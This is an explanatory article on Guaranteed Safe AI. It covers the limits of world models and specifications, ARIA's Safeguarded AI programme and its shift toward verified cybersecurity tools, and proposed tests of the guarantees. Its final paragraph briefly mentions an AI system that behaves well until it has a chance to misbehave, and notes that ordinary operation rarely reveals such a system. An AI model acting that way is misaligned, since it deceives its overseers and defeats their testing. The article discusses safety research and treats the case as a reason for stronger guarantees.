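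A guarantee that depends on a world model needs a monitor to check whether the model still applies. Another critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers such monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes they have a guarantee, which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional. The calculation also assumes that the backup is safe when the model has just failed. A car can often pull over, but a system that runs an electricity network may have no simple safe state.

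Checking the model's predictions against events does not reveal a wrong specification, because the predictions can all be correct while the agent does something harmful that nobody thought to forbid. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their specification excludes a particular harm, and have a 99% guarantee that the system will meet the specification. The probability of avoiding the harm is then at least 89%, since the two risks add up to at most 11%. Cutting the risk that the system violates the specification from 1% to 0.1% raises this minimum to only 89.9%, while halving the doubt about the specification raises it to 94%.

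The proof is still useful in this example because without it the engineers would also have to worry about whether the system meets the specification. That can be a serious worry in complicated software, and the study of verified distributed systems found no bugs in the protocols covered by the proofs. But if the 90% comes from experience with ordinary cases, Goodhart's law suggests it may be far too high.

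### How ARIA's programme changed course

ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. When the programme published its original thesis in early 2024, it planned to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

The plan included an £18 million grant for one organisation to carry out the machine learning research. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set an application deadline of 1 October 2025, but ARIA then cancelled the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected. He said that many of the capabilities the grant was meant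 to develop would probably become available anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

ARIA expanded its work on tools instead. The original toolkit was mainly for systems that control physical equipment. The new one is also meant for verifying software and hardware, and for making groups of AI agents easier to audit. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now carry data that once travelled through dedicated wires.

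Ammann, who has since become director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In it, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to the tools and gives another reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

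Neither reason implies that formal guarantees had failed, but the programme has moved closer to work its critics support. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for making AI systems themselves safe. A verified firewall can keep intruders out of a water company's network, for example, but it won't stop the company's own AI system from giving the pumps a harmful command. Ammann still intends to extend the tools, as they mature, to physical systems in energy, transport and medicine.

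As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people write and audit specifications, for instance by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Dickson also expected AI to help more with proofs than with specifications and models, but the two disagree about how soon AI can make specification and modelling easier. In 2024, Dickson doubted that anything short of superintelligence would help enough with modelling. AI has since advanced faster than Dalrymple expected, which is a reason to give less weight to forecasts from that time.

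### What would each side accept as evidence?

Dickson's test is to produce a strong proof about a system that operates in the physical world, such as a drone that provably cannot harm anyone. Dickson knew of no such proof for any engineered system. Hatfield-Dodds would need convincing that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. The critic who asked about human psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work would suit formal verification.

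For Ammann, success in the narrow sense means credible demonstrations on important systems before the programme ends in late 2027, along with the tools that make them possible. Users should be able to compare the results with what they have now. The programme is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system.

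A firewall that survived these attacks would meet Ammann's standard, but it would not answer Dickson, who already accepts that proofs about software are useful. A better test would use a physical system whose makers state a maximum failure rate in advance. Suppose they calculate that a controller for an electricity substation will exceed its voltage limits on at most one day in 1,000. A hundred substations could test this in a month, by running for a total of 3,000 days. If there were no violations and the days were roughly independent, observers could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was no higher than the stated maximum. Ten violations would be strong evidence against the world model, since the stated maximum implies an average of no more than three.

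The result would itself be an estimate, as Dickson would point out, but it would show whether the model had predicted the failure rate correctly, which a proof alone cannot do. It would be much weaker evidence about a rare storm, a determined attacker, or an AI system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Ordinary operation rarely tests such cases, and they are largely why supporters want proofs.
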